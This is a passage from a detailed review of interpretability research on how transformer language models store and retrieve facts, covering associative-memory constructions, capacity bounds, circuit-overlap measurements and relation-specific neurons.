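Cell 6 contains a 1 and contributes to the answers for Mary, Paul and Lisa, so it stands for neither male nor female. Each answer depends on several cells, and most of the cells in use contribute to several answers. Someone who saw only the array's contents would find no meaningful parts, but the equation describes the whole scheme in one line.

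The three sports work the same way if the builder numbers them 0, 1 and 2 and adds modulo 3. With four cells per name, Lehmann and colleagues put the overhead at about 3%, which would mean roughly 2,450 bits for 1,500 athletes. The description must also include the hash functions. Perfectly random functions would need a very long description, but Walzer notes that practical ones start from a short seed and behave almost as well.

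So an incompressible table can still have a storage scheme that can be described in one sentence. This doesn't show that a trained network uses such a scheme. People designed the array, chose its hash functions and know the equation, whereas gradient descent may arrive at something with no regular procedure. To settle this, researchers have to study networks and work out which schemes their weights can implement.

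Google DeepMind's team does not rule out other kinds of explanation. One possibility is that each neuron makes a weak prediction, with errors unrelated to those of the others, and the network adds these predictions up. But whenever an experiment refutes one such idea, several similar ones remain, and these are often harder to test. The team also questions how useful this explanation would be, since knowing that a network adds up thousands of weak predictions would not help anyone understand a particular answer.

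In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) treats factual recall as an instance of a general operation in deep learning models, in which a linear layer retrieves stored vectors and scales each one by an input activation. Beckmann contrasts this with the usual picture, in which networks build complex features by combining simpler ones. The operation has a short general description, but specifying the facts still requires listing the stored vectors.

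### Leaving the lookup as a black box

Nanda and colleagues suspected that the lookup might be fundamentally uninterpretable, but wrote that they were nowhere near able to rule out an explanation.

Some of the team's pessimism came from toy models with one or two MLP layers, which it trained to map pairs of integers to random yes-or-no labels. Unlike the athletes' names, the integers gave no clues to the answer, and the team could generate as much data as it liked, but the toy models were no easier to interpret. The fourth post leaves out these experiments because the results were uniformly negative, so readers cannot judge how thoroughly the team searched.

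For simple facts about named things, Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector, as researchers already do with the table of token embeddings. Researchers can then study which attributes the vector represents and how later layers use them, without knowing how the early layers computed it. Nanda and colleagues expect most of the computation that matters for understanding a model's behaviour to happen in those later layers.

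This is more reasonable here than it would be for a whole language model, because the inputs are limited to known names. Anyone could call a whole model a giant table from text to text, so doing that would be a poor way to study it. The early layers also largely ignore the text before an athlete's name, so they can do little except supply facts about the athlete. Researchers may overlook some of the facts that the box supplies, so Nanda and colleagues suggest checking how much of the model's performance the known facts account for.

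Google DeepMind's team also suggests asking why a model gives an answer instead of how, for example by using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's output. These would reveal little about a network trained directly on a table of facts, because the relevant training example is already known. They could be more informative for language models, which memorize facts while learning to predict text.

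In a comment on the first post by Nanda and colleagues, Lawrence Chan largely agreed with its pessimism. Chan noted that language models can often reproduce canary strings, which are arbitrary sequences that people put in documents to detect whether a model has trained on those documents. These strings seem to have no macrofeatures. Chan hoped that researchers could still recognize the circuits that use stored facts, even if they never understood how the model retrieves them, and that this would be enough to understand any dangerous capability. Chan recommended more toy models to anyone still studying the lookup itself.

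Chan also called "Michael Jordan" a macrofeature, whereas the fourth post classifies it as a microfeature. Both can be right, because the distinction depends on what counts as an example. Jordan is only one entry in a list of 1,500 athletes, but his name appears in many sentences of ordinary text, and recognizing it helps a model predict the next word in all of them. So a feature that is useless for generalizing across athletes can still be a meaningful part of a language model.

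Nanda later counted the project among several reasons to give up on fully reverse-engineering models. Nanda had come to favour other approaches, such as transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a more readable approximation. According to the same review, few researchers had built on the athlete study.

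## The view that fact storage can be written down as a construction

A retrieval array can hold an incompressible table and still work by a one-line rule. Several groups have tried to find similarly short rules for parts of a transformer. They calculate the weights of a matrix or an MLP layer directly from a list of facts and prove how many facts the result can hold. If trained models store facts in one of these ways, the lookup that Nanda and colleagues could not explain has a short description.

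### A memory made of products

The simplest construction is a single matrix. Each fact is a pair of vectors, a key k for the subject and a value v for the attribute, and the matrix is a sum over all the facts:

W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

Each term v_i k_iᵀ is itself a matrix, whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th coordinate of v_i times the b-th coordinate of k_i. Multiplying W by a query vector q gives

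W q = Σ_i (k_i · q) v_i

The output is therefore a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the query. The memory's answer is the value whose dot product with this output is largest, just as a language model's top token is the one with the largest logit. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces such memories to neural models of the early 1970s. Theorists call the sum Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

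Suppose the keys for France, Italy and Japan are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the values for Paris, Rome and Tokyo are also perpendicular. The query "France" overlaps by 1 with its own key and by 0 with the other two, so the output is exactly Paris.

Now add Peru. Three dimensions have no room for a fourth perpendicular key, so Peru's has to overlap with the others. Let it be (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which also has length 1, and to keep things simple let its value, Lima, be perpendicular to the other values. The query "Peru" now returns

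Lima + 0.67 Paris + 0.67 Rome + 0.33 Tokyo

Lima still has the highest score, but it leads by 0.33 instead of 1. The other terms are interference, like that between features in superposition. The interference also affects the older facts, since "France" now returns Paris plus 0.67 of Lima.

Interference turns into an error when several facts share a value. If the matrix stores continents instead of capitals, the query "Peru" picks up 0.67 of Europe from France and another 0.67 from Italy, so Europe scores 1.33 and South America only 1. A different matrix could get all four continents right, so this error comes from the Hebbian sum. But shared values also limit linear memories in general. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) reports that a linear memory for vectors with d dimensions may hold as few as d facts when facts share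 values. The athletes' sports are an extreme case, with about 1,500 names and three answers.

### How many facts fit

A matrix with d² weights can store only d facts if the keys have to be perpendicular. It can store far more if the keys can overlap slightly, because the output only has to be closer to the right value than to any other. Nichani and colleagues proved that when the keys and values point in random directions and no two facts share a value, the Hebbian sum stores N facts as long as d² is larger than N times some power of log N, so the number of facts it can store is nearly proportional to the number of weights.

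Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the limit for the best possible matrix:

N log N / d² = 1/2

With 1,000 dimensions, and so a million weights, this gives about 46,500 facts, or about 0.72 bits per weight. Perpendicular keys give 1,000 facts. The formula is exact only as d grows without limit, and the small matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained held somewhat more than it predicts.

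A matrix between d-dimensional vectors can't have more than d² weights, but an MLP layer can have as many neurons as its designer likes. Its nonlinearity also reduces interference. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, the input weights of the m neurons are random, and the output weights are a sum over the facts, as in the Hebbian matrix. With enough neurons the layer computes approximately

MLP(q) ≈ Σ_i (k_i · q)^p v_i

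where p is a whole number that depends on the construction. A query overlaps by 1 with its own key, and 1 to any power is still 1, while overlaps smaller than 1 shrink. For the query "Peru" in the memory for continents, the scores are:

| Power p | Europe | South America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the matrix) | 1.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.04 |

Squaring the overlaps is enough to correct the answer. A higher power suppresses interference further, but the layer needs more neurons to approximate it. Nichani and colleagues proved that the layer can store N facts when md exceeds N times a power of log N. Since the layer has 2md weights, its capacity is again nearly linear in the number of parameters. When they trained linear and MLP memories by gradient descent, the number of facts the memories could store grew at about the predicted rate.

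They then extended the result to a one-layer transformer that had to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and output the attribute. It can do this perfectly if it has nearly as many attention weights, or nearly as many MLP weights, as there are facts, so the theory allows storage in attention as well as in MLP layers. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that attention heads also store facts. Nichani and colleagues also analyzed how a simplified version of the transformer learns. It first learns to output answers typical of the relation, whatever the subject, much as relation heads do in Pythia.

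*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can also store about md facts when its prompts are short.

A "nearly linear" number of weights can still be far above the minimum, however. A table of F facts with F possible values takes F log₂ F bits, so if every weight holds a fixed number of bits, any scheme needs at least about F log F weights. Experiments have found that trained language models store facts at this best possible rate. According to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), the number of weights in Nichani and colleagues' proof for MLPs exceeds the minimum by a factor of (log F)¹¹. For a million facts, log F is about 14, so the factor is about 4 trillion. The construction works far better in practice than its proof guarantees,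 but with a gap that large, the theory does not explain how trained models store facts so efficiently.

### Solving for the weights

Dugan and colleagues closed most of the gap with a construction that treats fact storage as a system of equations. Its encoder turns each key into a short code for the right value, and its decoder expands the code into a full output vector.

1. For each value, calculate the output vector that would put it furthest ahead of its competitors.
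2. Multiply each of these d-dimensional vectors by a random matrix to compress it into a code of c numbers. Random projections roughly preserve the dot products between vectors, so c only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of values.
3. Build one group of neurons for each of the c numbers. A neuron multiplies two terms, σ(g · x) and a · x, where σ is a nonlinear function and g and a are its two vectors of input weights. The group's output is the sum over its neurons. Choose every g at random and solve for the a's.
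4. Multiply the code by the same random matrix, turned round, to get an output vector with d dimensions again.

The third step works because the output depends linearly on the a's once the g's are fixed. Each fact then gives one linear equation, which requires the group to output a particular number for that fact's key. A group of h neurons has hd unknowns, so the equations have a solution for almost any set of keys when hd is at least the number of facts. With a million facts and 1,000 dimensions, each group needs 1,000 neurons.

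The first step is needed because the best output for "Paris" is not always the vector for Paris. If two values point in the same direction and one is twice as long, outputting the shorter one gives the longer one the higher score, and the best output for the shorter one points the opposite way. Dugan and colleagues define the decodability of a set of values as the smallest lead, after adjusting for length, that the best outputs can achieve. Decodability falls when values are tightly clustered. For a fixed number of facts, it predicted more than 97% of the variation in how large an MLP had to be, both for their construction and for MLPs trained by gradient descent. This result links the construction to trained networks, but it concerns how hard the task is, not how the networks solve it.

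The encoder resembles the retrieval array, which also stores each fact as an equation over shared cells. In both, no weight belongs to a particular fact, and changing one answer can alter the solution for the whole group. A person can still state the procedure completely.

When the values are not too tightly clustered, the number of weights grows as F log F, the best possible rate. The construction needs about 20 times as many weights as a trained MLP that stores the same facts. Training the encoder and decoder by gradient descent, while keeping the same design, reduces this to about 4 times as many. So part of the inefficiency comes from how the construction sets its weights, and part may come from the division into encoder and decoder.

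### An MLP as a Hebbian memory

In July 2026, several of the same researchers returned to the Hebbian sum. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use a layer with two random matrices, A and G:

φ(x) = Ax ⊙ Gx

MLP(x) = B φ(x), with B = Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ

Here ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. B is a Hebbian matrix like W, except that it stores φ(k_i) in place of the key. Substituting B into the formula gives

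MLP(q) = Σ_i (φ(k_i) · φ(q)) v_i ≈ Σ_i (k_i · q)² v_i

This is the memory with p = 2, and the approximation improves as the layer gets wider. The construction requires no training or equation solving, and adding a term to B stores a new fact.

Garcia and colleagues study the margin, which is the lead of the right value over its closest competitor. For random keys and values, they show that

margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (md))

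where C is a constant. The 1 comes from the query's own key, and the rest is the worst interference that the other facts are likely to cause together. The margin stays positive as long as md is larger than some multiple of F log F. A layer with W weights can therefore store

F = Θ(W / log W)

facts, where Θ means "grows in proportion to". This matches the best possible rate if one counts weights. If one counts bits, the construction needs an additional logarithmic factor, because the weights have to be more precise as the number of facts grows. Clustered keys and values, which are normal in language models, also reduce the capacity.

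A small positive margin is enough for correct recall when the query equals a stored key. Inside a transformer, though, attention mixes the subject's vector with those of other tokens, so the MLP receives a noisy query. In the example with squared overlaps, South America leads Europe by only 0.11, so the answer would change if the query shifted slightly towards France or Italy. Garcia and colleagues tested this with a task in which a single key appears among meaningless tokens. They placed trained MLPs of increasing width in a transformer block and kept their weights frozen. The MLPs stored all the facts as soon as the margin became positive, but the block answered reliably only once the margin was clearly above zero.

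Their construction tolerates errors in the query up to about √(d / (F log F)), for keys of length 1. With d = 1,000 dimensions and F = 100,000 facts, this is roughly 0.03, ignoring a constant factor, and it shrinks as more facts are stored. Dugan and colleagues had found a similar trade-off. Rescaling tightly clustered values let their construction store the same facts with up to 32 times fewer weights, but it also made the MLP more sensitive to small changes in the query and harder for a transformer to use.

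The table compares how many weights the constructions need for the same number of facts.

| Construction | Compared with a trained MLP | Compared with Nichani and colleagues' MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues | about 20 times as many | 5 to 150 times fewer |
| Garcia and colleagues, MLP alone | 6 to 10 times as many | 10 to 104 times fewer |
| Garcia and colleagues, inside a transformer | at most 3 times as many | 15 to 63 times fewer |

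The figures for Garcia and colleagues come from their most efficient variant, which replaces the random matrices with ones fitted to the keys and values by least squares. This variant comes closest to a trained network, but its formula is not the simplest.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP of this type is exactly a Hebbian memory, once one corrects for correlations between its neurons. For any sufficiently varied set of inputs, the MLP's output for a new query equals a sum of its outputs for those inputs, each weighted by a measure of the input's similarity to the query. This follows from algebra alone, so it also holds for an MLP with random weights that has learned nothing. To show that a trained layer retrieves facts in this way, one would have to find that its similarity measure is high for a subject's own key and close to zero for other subjects' keys. In a post about the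 work, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), the researchers list as an open question whether the theory describes pretrained language models.

Even if it did, recall would be compact only in some senses. The storage scheme of a Hebbian MLP has a short description, and the same neurons serve all the facts. But every fact contributes to the output weights of practically every neuron, and practically every neuron helps recall every fact. Recalling one fact therefore takes no fewer neurons than recalling any other part of the table, and looking at a single neuron would reveal only a random mixture of subjects. Google DeepMind's team saw roughly this in most of the neurons in its athlete circuit.

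### What a readable memory costs

A constructed memory can also be made easier to read by making it larger. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) give every subject, relation and answer its own vector, perpendicular to the others, and assign three neurons to each subject-answer pair. One neuron detects the subject together with the relations that link it to the answer, and outputs the answer. The other two recover the relation or the subject when either is missing. Each neuron's function is readable from its weights, but 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require three million neurons.

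Huang and colleagues also froze this memory and trained the attention layer in front of it to infer a relation from examples, as in "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The attention layer learned to put equal weight on the two members of each example pair and different weights on different pairs. A similar pattern emerged when they replaced the constructed memory with a pretrained MLP. At least in this task, the rest of a network can learn to use a memory in much the same way whether or not the memory is readable. This gives some support to treating the lookup as a black box, but it also means a model's attention patterns may reveal little about how it stores facts.

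Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three current language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to write the weights of a small model for multiple-choice science questions without training it. Given a free choice of design, all three chose a readable memory, writing facts as plain sentences and compiling them into a sparse table with a fixed lookup procedure. Claude's first model had 4,288 rows and answered 50.8% of questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. When Ok and Lee kept only the best-matching row for each possible answer, it still scored 49.1%. Deleting one written line changed about one answer in a test of 3,530 questions.

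When Claude wrote the same facts into a transformer, the transformer did worse than a keyword search through the sentences. Ok and Lee consider this consistent with interference between overlapping keys. A table is useful to an author who has to trace each mistake to a line and correct it. Gradient descent works without tracing mistakes to lines, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a table.

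### Facts in the subject's vector

In an associative memory, the subject's vector is an arbitrary label, and the facts are stored in the weights that act on it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a model in which the subject's vector instead holds the facts and the MLP only selects one of them.

Suppose there are N subjects and R relations, such as birthplace, occupation and native language. In the construction, each subject's vector has one block per relation, and each block contains a code for the right attribute. Marie Curie's vector would contain codes for Warsaw, physicist and Polish. The MLP receives this vector along with one for the relation, suppresses the blocks that belong to other relations and passes on the one that remains. A code that distinguishes N attributes only needs a length proportional to log N, so

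d = 6R log N + 1

dimensions are enough, and the width of the MLP also grows only with R log N.

An MLP this small does not bring total storage below the minimum length of the table, because the facts are stored in the subject vectors instead. The N subject vectors together contain about NR log N numbers, as many as an efficient MLP memory would need. The advantage is in computation, since a model fetches one subject vector at a time but has to multiply by all the weights of an MLP.

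The researchers then checked whether training produces this arrangement. They gave one-layer transformers 4,096 subjects with up to 16 random facts each. When training could change the subject vectors, 128 dimensions were enough for the model to learn every fact. When the subject vectors stayed at their random starting values, a model with 16 relations needed 512 dimensions. The trained subject vectors also had the predicted structure. A linear map for each relation could recover the right attribute from them almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the frozen random vectors.

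The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that replaced all the facts. The researchers trained a model, fitted the linear maps and froze everything. They then drew a new set of random facts and calculated subject vectors from which the existing maps would read the new answers. Given these vectors, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. The MLP had never encountered those facts, so it could not have been storing them. It had learned to pick out the attribute for a given relation from whatever vector it received.

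The two kinds of storage also produce different errors. When a model with trainable vectors had too few dimensions for its 16 relations, 78% to 84% of its errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if it gave Curie's occupation when asked for her birthplace. At about 57% accuracy, such confusions made up 84% of the errors with trainable vectors and 39% with frozen ones. Researchers could look for the same difference in a pretrained language model's errors, but this study did not.

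This account leaves out the hardest part of recall for real names. The synthetic subjects were single tokens, each with a vector that training could fill with facts. For a name like "Michael Jordan", early layers first have to produce such a vector, and Google DeepMind's team was trying to explain that lookup. The researchers accept that the structure may emerge in middle layers in real models. In their linear probes of pretrained models, the score for facts about people was 0.69 at the best layer but 0.44 at the input embeddings.

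The geometric and associative accounts may therefore describe different stages of recall in the same model. An associative memory in the early layers could turn a name into a vector that contains the person's attributes, and later layers could select among those attributes. The experiment with new facts would then be evidence about how the later layers select, but it wouldn't explain the memory.

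### From constructions to trained networks

A construction proves that certain weights would work, but training may arrive at different ones, even when both store facts at the same rate. For example, the capacity of the best linear memory scales like that of the Hebbian sum, apart from logarithmic factors, but Giorlandino and colleagues show that it stores facts by a different mechanism. The Hebbian sum gives right answers high scores on average, but the scores vary widely, so some fall below a competitor's. The best linear memory raises each right answer's score just above the level that the strongest competitors typically reach. The two are easy to confuse if one measures only how capacity grows with size.

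*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* (2026) compares a construction with a trained network that is small enough to understand completely. The network takes a first name and a surname from a set of eight famous athletes and classifies whether they belong together. The first handmade solution has six neurons. Each neuron responds to four of the athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. "Babe Ruth" activates three and "Peyton Ruth" only two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. This is a working version of the neurons described in the single-step hypothesis about the athlete lookup.

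In a trained network with six neurons, a couple of neurons followed this scheme as predicted, but others formed pairs that used a method the researchers had not thought of. Each first name gets a number, and the matching surname gets its negative. "Peyton" might be 2 and "Manning" −2, so the real name adds up to zero. If "Ruth" is −1, then "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1, and one neuron of the pair responds to this nonzero sum, which counts as evidence against the name. Two such neurons can recognize any number of people, provided that no two people share a first name or surname. But they do not record which person it is, so a language model could not use them alone to look up a sport.

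An open challenge from July 2026 turned a larger version of this problem into a benchmark for how well researchers understand fact storage. Each fact is a pair of input tokens with a random label. The network sums one vector per token, passes the result through a layer of neurons and reads off the label. Contestants must write down the network's weights without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimizer, and try to store as many facts as a trained network can.

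The two researchers behind the challenge began with their own scheme, which assigned overlapping sets of neurons to the labels. They chose the input weights so that all of a label's neurons are inactive whenever that label is correct. Each active neuron lowers the score of every label whose set includes it. The correct label therefore scores exactly zero, and most wrong labels score below zero.

At 90% accuracy, the capacity of the handwritten networks grew as the model's dimension to the power 1.93, almost as fast as the 1.97 for trained networks, but was about 9.7 times lower. Training the output weights while keeping the handwritten input weights reduced the gap to about 3.5 times. When the network had to get every fact right, the fully handwritten version fell further behind as it grew.

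The handwritten input weights are all −1, 0 or 1, whereas the trained ones formed broad clusters and spread out further when the network was full. Trained networks seemed to represent facts through patterns of active neurons instead of silent ones. In preliminary tests, an adapted version of Dugan and colleagues' construction stored more facts than the handwritten scheme, but the two researchers did not switch to it because it seemed very unlike anything gradient descent would learn.

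According to one of the researchers, AI agents have since found handwritten solutions that store about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. This closes the gap in capacity but does not show that the solutions work the way trained networks do, so the researcher has given the agents the harder goal of finding solutions whose weights and neuron activity also resemble those of a trained network.

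## Whether different facts use the same components

The four views predict different amounts of overlap between the circuits for different facts. If one general procedure serves all facts, their circuits should contain mostly the same components, and a circuit found from a hundred facts should need few additions to cover the next hundred. If a model stores its facts separately, each new fact should add its own components. The additive view predicts partial overlap, since facts with the same relation should share relation heads and facts about the same subject should share subject heads.

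These predictions depend on how large a component is. Two facts can both need the MLP in layer 5 but use different neurons within it. In a Hebbian memory, all facts share nearly every neuron, yet the memory still has to grow as facts are added, so a large overlap doesn't by itself show that recall follows a general procedure.

### Circuits for whole relations

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, extracted circuits for many kinds of knowledge, mainly from GPT-2 medium. They tested the edges between heads and MLP layers one at a time. To test an edge e, they set what the first component contributes to the second component's input to zero, and calculated

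S(e) = log P(answer) − log P(answer without e)

If S(e) was below a threshold, they deleted the edge for good and went on to the next one. They tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. At 0.01, they kept an edge only if deleting it lowered the probability of the right answer by at least about 1%.

Each circuit covers one relation. The table shows how often the right answer was among the top ten tokens, first for the facts used to build the circuit and then for other facts with the same relation. The full model scores 100% on the first group because Yao and colleagues selected only facts for which its top ten tokens included the right answer.

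| Relation | Edges in circuit | Circuit, same facts | Full model, other facts | Circuit, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 451 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Country's language | 329 | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Person's native language | 92 | 76% | 50% | 76% |

Some of the 14 relations concern word forms, common sense or social bias. Across all 14, the circuits kept less than 10% of the graph and averaged 73% on the facts used to build them. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the other facts.

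On some relations the circuit did better than the whole model. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the rest of the model adds noise. Their deletion rule may also contribute, because S(e) is negative for any edge that lowers the probability of the right answer, so the rule removes those edges. The top-ten score is also lenient, since a circuit that raised the scores of all common languages could put "French" in the top ten without using any information about France. The zero for capitals is puzzling, because the same paper lists all 24 capitals in the dataset as within GPT-2 medium's top ten.

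Some heads recurred across relations. Head 12 in layer 21 was in the circuits for cities' countries, countries' languages and the birthplaces that people's names suggest. Head 14 in layer 7 was in those for official languages and official currencies. Yao and colleagues also compared the circuit for recalling a superhero's real identity with the circuit for the reverse, and about 70% of the nodes in one were also in the other.

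This is evidence that different relations share some components. It doesn't show whether two facts share a mechanism, because each circuit is an average over a relation's facts and counts a whole MLP layer as one node.

### How the method changes the overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table gives invented importance scores for six edges and two facts.

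| Edge | Colosseum → Italy | Sushi → Japan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| d | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| e | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| f | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the Colosseum circuit has edges a, b and c, and the sushi circuit has edges a, b and d. They share two of the four distinct edges, so the overlap is 50%. (Dividing by the size of one circuit instead, as Yao and colleagues did, gives 67%.) Changing the threshold changes the overlap, even though the model stays the same. At 0.35, both circuits contain only a and b, so the overlap is 100%. At 0.05, each circuit has one more edge than at 0.2, which the other lacks, and the overlap falls to 33%. At 0.03, it rises again to 67%.

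Averaging the scores before applying a threshold of 0.1 gives a single circuit of a, b, c and d, which doesn't show that c matters only for Italy and d only for Japan. With a hundred facts, an edge that scores 0.3 for one fact and zero for the rest averages 0.003, so the threshold removes it. A circuit averaged over many facts will therefore look general even if the model also has separate components for each fact.

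A larger minority can have the opposite effect. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with their box questions, and a one-tenth share of arithmetic raised the circuit's faithfulness on arithmetic from about 6% to 87%.

The overlap also depends on the baseline, the value that replaces a removed activation. Zero ablation also removes general-purpose processing that any prompt needs, so circuits for different facts will tend to overlap. If the replacement comes from another prompt about the same relation, components that carry only information about the relation seem unimportant, and the remaining circuit is more specific to the subject.

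*Beyond Importance* (2026) measures how sensitive GPT-2 small's output is, during factual recall, to swapping a component's activation between two prompts. For the first MLP layer, this sensitivity was 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they shared the subject, and 0.081 when they shared the relation. That layer therefore seems to carry mostly information about the relation or the wording of the template. Attention in layer 9 showed the reverse pattern. The first MLP layer ranked first among the model's 24 attention and MLP layers by this measure, but ninth by zero ablation and eleventh by direct logit attribution.

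Even with the method fixed, the choice of prompts introduces noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task and found that these effects varied widely between prompts. Faster approximations added more variation. The resulting circuits changed when the researchers resampled the prompts, corrupted them differently or used medians instead of means. They recommend repeating each extraction on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

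Two circuits for the same task can also share very few edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 and then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both gave the right answer every time. Of the 2,351 edges in the two circuits combined, 96 (4.1%) were in both. As Chen and colleagues collected 20 such circuits, the total number of distinct edges kept growing and the number common to every circuit kept shrinking.

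If facts are stored separately, the same pattern should appear as researchers add facts, but here the task never changed. Low overlap between the circuits for two facts is therefore evidence of separate storage only if repeated searches for one fact find circuits that overlap much more.

### Circuits for single prompts

One way to avoid averaging is to extract a circuit for each prompt and then count which components recur. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of components as each example's circuit, then built the task's circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

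| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Different examples of a task used mostly the same attention heads and MLP layers, but so did examples of unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Neurons were far more specific to a task, though few recurred across examples of that task. A second scoring method gave a similar contrast.

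None of the six tasks is pure factual recall. The closest are two sets of multiple-choice science questions. Still, the result makes it hard to conclude much from two facts sharing MLP layers, since addition and science questions also share many MLP layers.

Li and Subramani's measure could miss groups of facts that share neurons, so the low figure for neurons doesn't necessarily mean that each example has its own. For instance, a neuron that a model used for every basketball player would not count as recurring if basketball players made up only a third of the examples. The scoring method also had a large effect. At the level of heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than the first method's circuits for different tasks (0.56).

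Even a shared attention head may not do the same thing on every prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the signals that cause each head to attend to a particular token. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for "Mary and John" prompts fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, the groups depended on the template's wording instead.

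In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 9 moved the right name to the output in both groups, but it received different signals in each, which a list of the heads alone would not show. When the right name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item of a pair. When it came first, the layer 9 head relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

Franco and colleagues traced only one factual prompt, in which Gemma-2 2B names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their method does not trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. Their study therefore cannot compare how the early MLP layers look up different subjects, which is the step most relevant to whether facts are stored separately.

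Rai and colleagues instead grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each one, and extracted a circuit for each group. When they mixed "Mary and John" prompts with prompts from a copying task, GPT-2's prompts fell into seven groups, and no group contained prompts from both tasks. They also grouped prompts from pairs of variants of the same task. In the seven pairs where each variant's circuit had failed on the other's prompts, the groups mostly separated the two variants. In pairs where at least one circuit had worked on the other variant's prompts, the groups were not consistently more meaningful than random ones.

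A model can use different circuits for prompts that researchers treat as one task. Rai and colleagues did not test their method on factual prompts, for which they only cite the additive mechanisms that Chughtai and colleagues described. The method could show whether facts group by relation, by type of subject or in some way that researchers haven't thought of.

### Neurons that respond to a relation

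Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that serve one relation regardless of the fact's subject. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 on 12 relations, each with roughly 300 or more facts.

1. For each relation, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and four times as many prompts with other relations.
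2. They averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of a prompt.
3. They ranked the neurons by average precision, a score that reaches 1 when every prompt with the relation activates the neuron more than any other prompt does.
4. They set the top 3,000 neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts about subjects that they had not used in the ranking.

In the smaller model, 3,000 neurons are about 0.4% of the total. Liu and colleagues define neurons broadly, counting an MLP layer's gates and output coordinates as well. Deactivating a relation's neurons noticeably lowered accuracy for most relations, while deactivating 3,000 random neurons had little effect. Since the test facts had new subjects, the drop in accuracy must come from something the facts of a relation share.

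Accuracy fell to zero in only one case, when the larger model was recalling which countries landmarks are in. Deactivating more neurons made the model fail on more facts, which Liu and colleagues call cumulativity. Facts with the same relation therefore don't depend equally on the same neurons. How easily the model lost a fact seemed related to how often that fact appeared in the pretraining data.

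Liu and colleagues also describe versatility, meaning one relation's neurons can matter for another. In both models, deactivating the neurons for a person's sport lowered accuracy on the position the person plays, but the reverse did not hold. Less obviously, the neurons for a star's constellation affected answers about a landmark's continent. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve location.

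The third property is interference, meaning that deactivating one relation's neurons sometimes improved answers about another. This was more common in the smaller model, where deactivating neurons for several other relations raised accuracy on questions about people's mothers. Removing a component can therefore improve recall of some facts and harm recall of others, and an average over both would hide these effects.

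The 3,000 neurons for people's mothers and the 3,000 for their fathers had 2,053 in common, a Jaccard overlap of 52%, but these two relations also shared many subjects. Occupations and sports positions had almost no subjects in common and shared 297 neurons, an overlap of 5%. Two random sets of 3,000 would share about 11. Neuron overlap poorly predicted how much deactivating one relation's neurons affected another relation. The pattern of these effects also differed between the two models.

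These results support the idea that facts with the same relation share components, as both the three-step and the additive view would predict. They provide little evidence about how the model stores any particular fact, because the selection favours neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. Some of these neurons may just detect words such as "CEO", since the prompts for each relation came from templates. But word detection can't be the whole explanation, because some of the neurons also worked in other languages.

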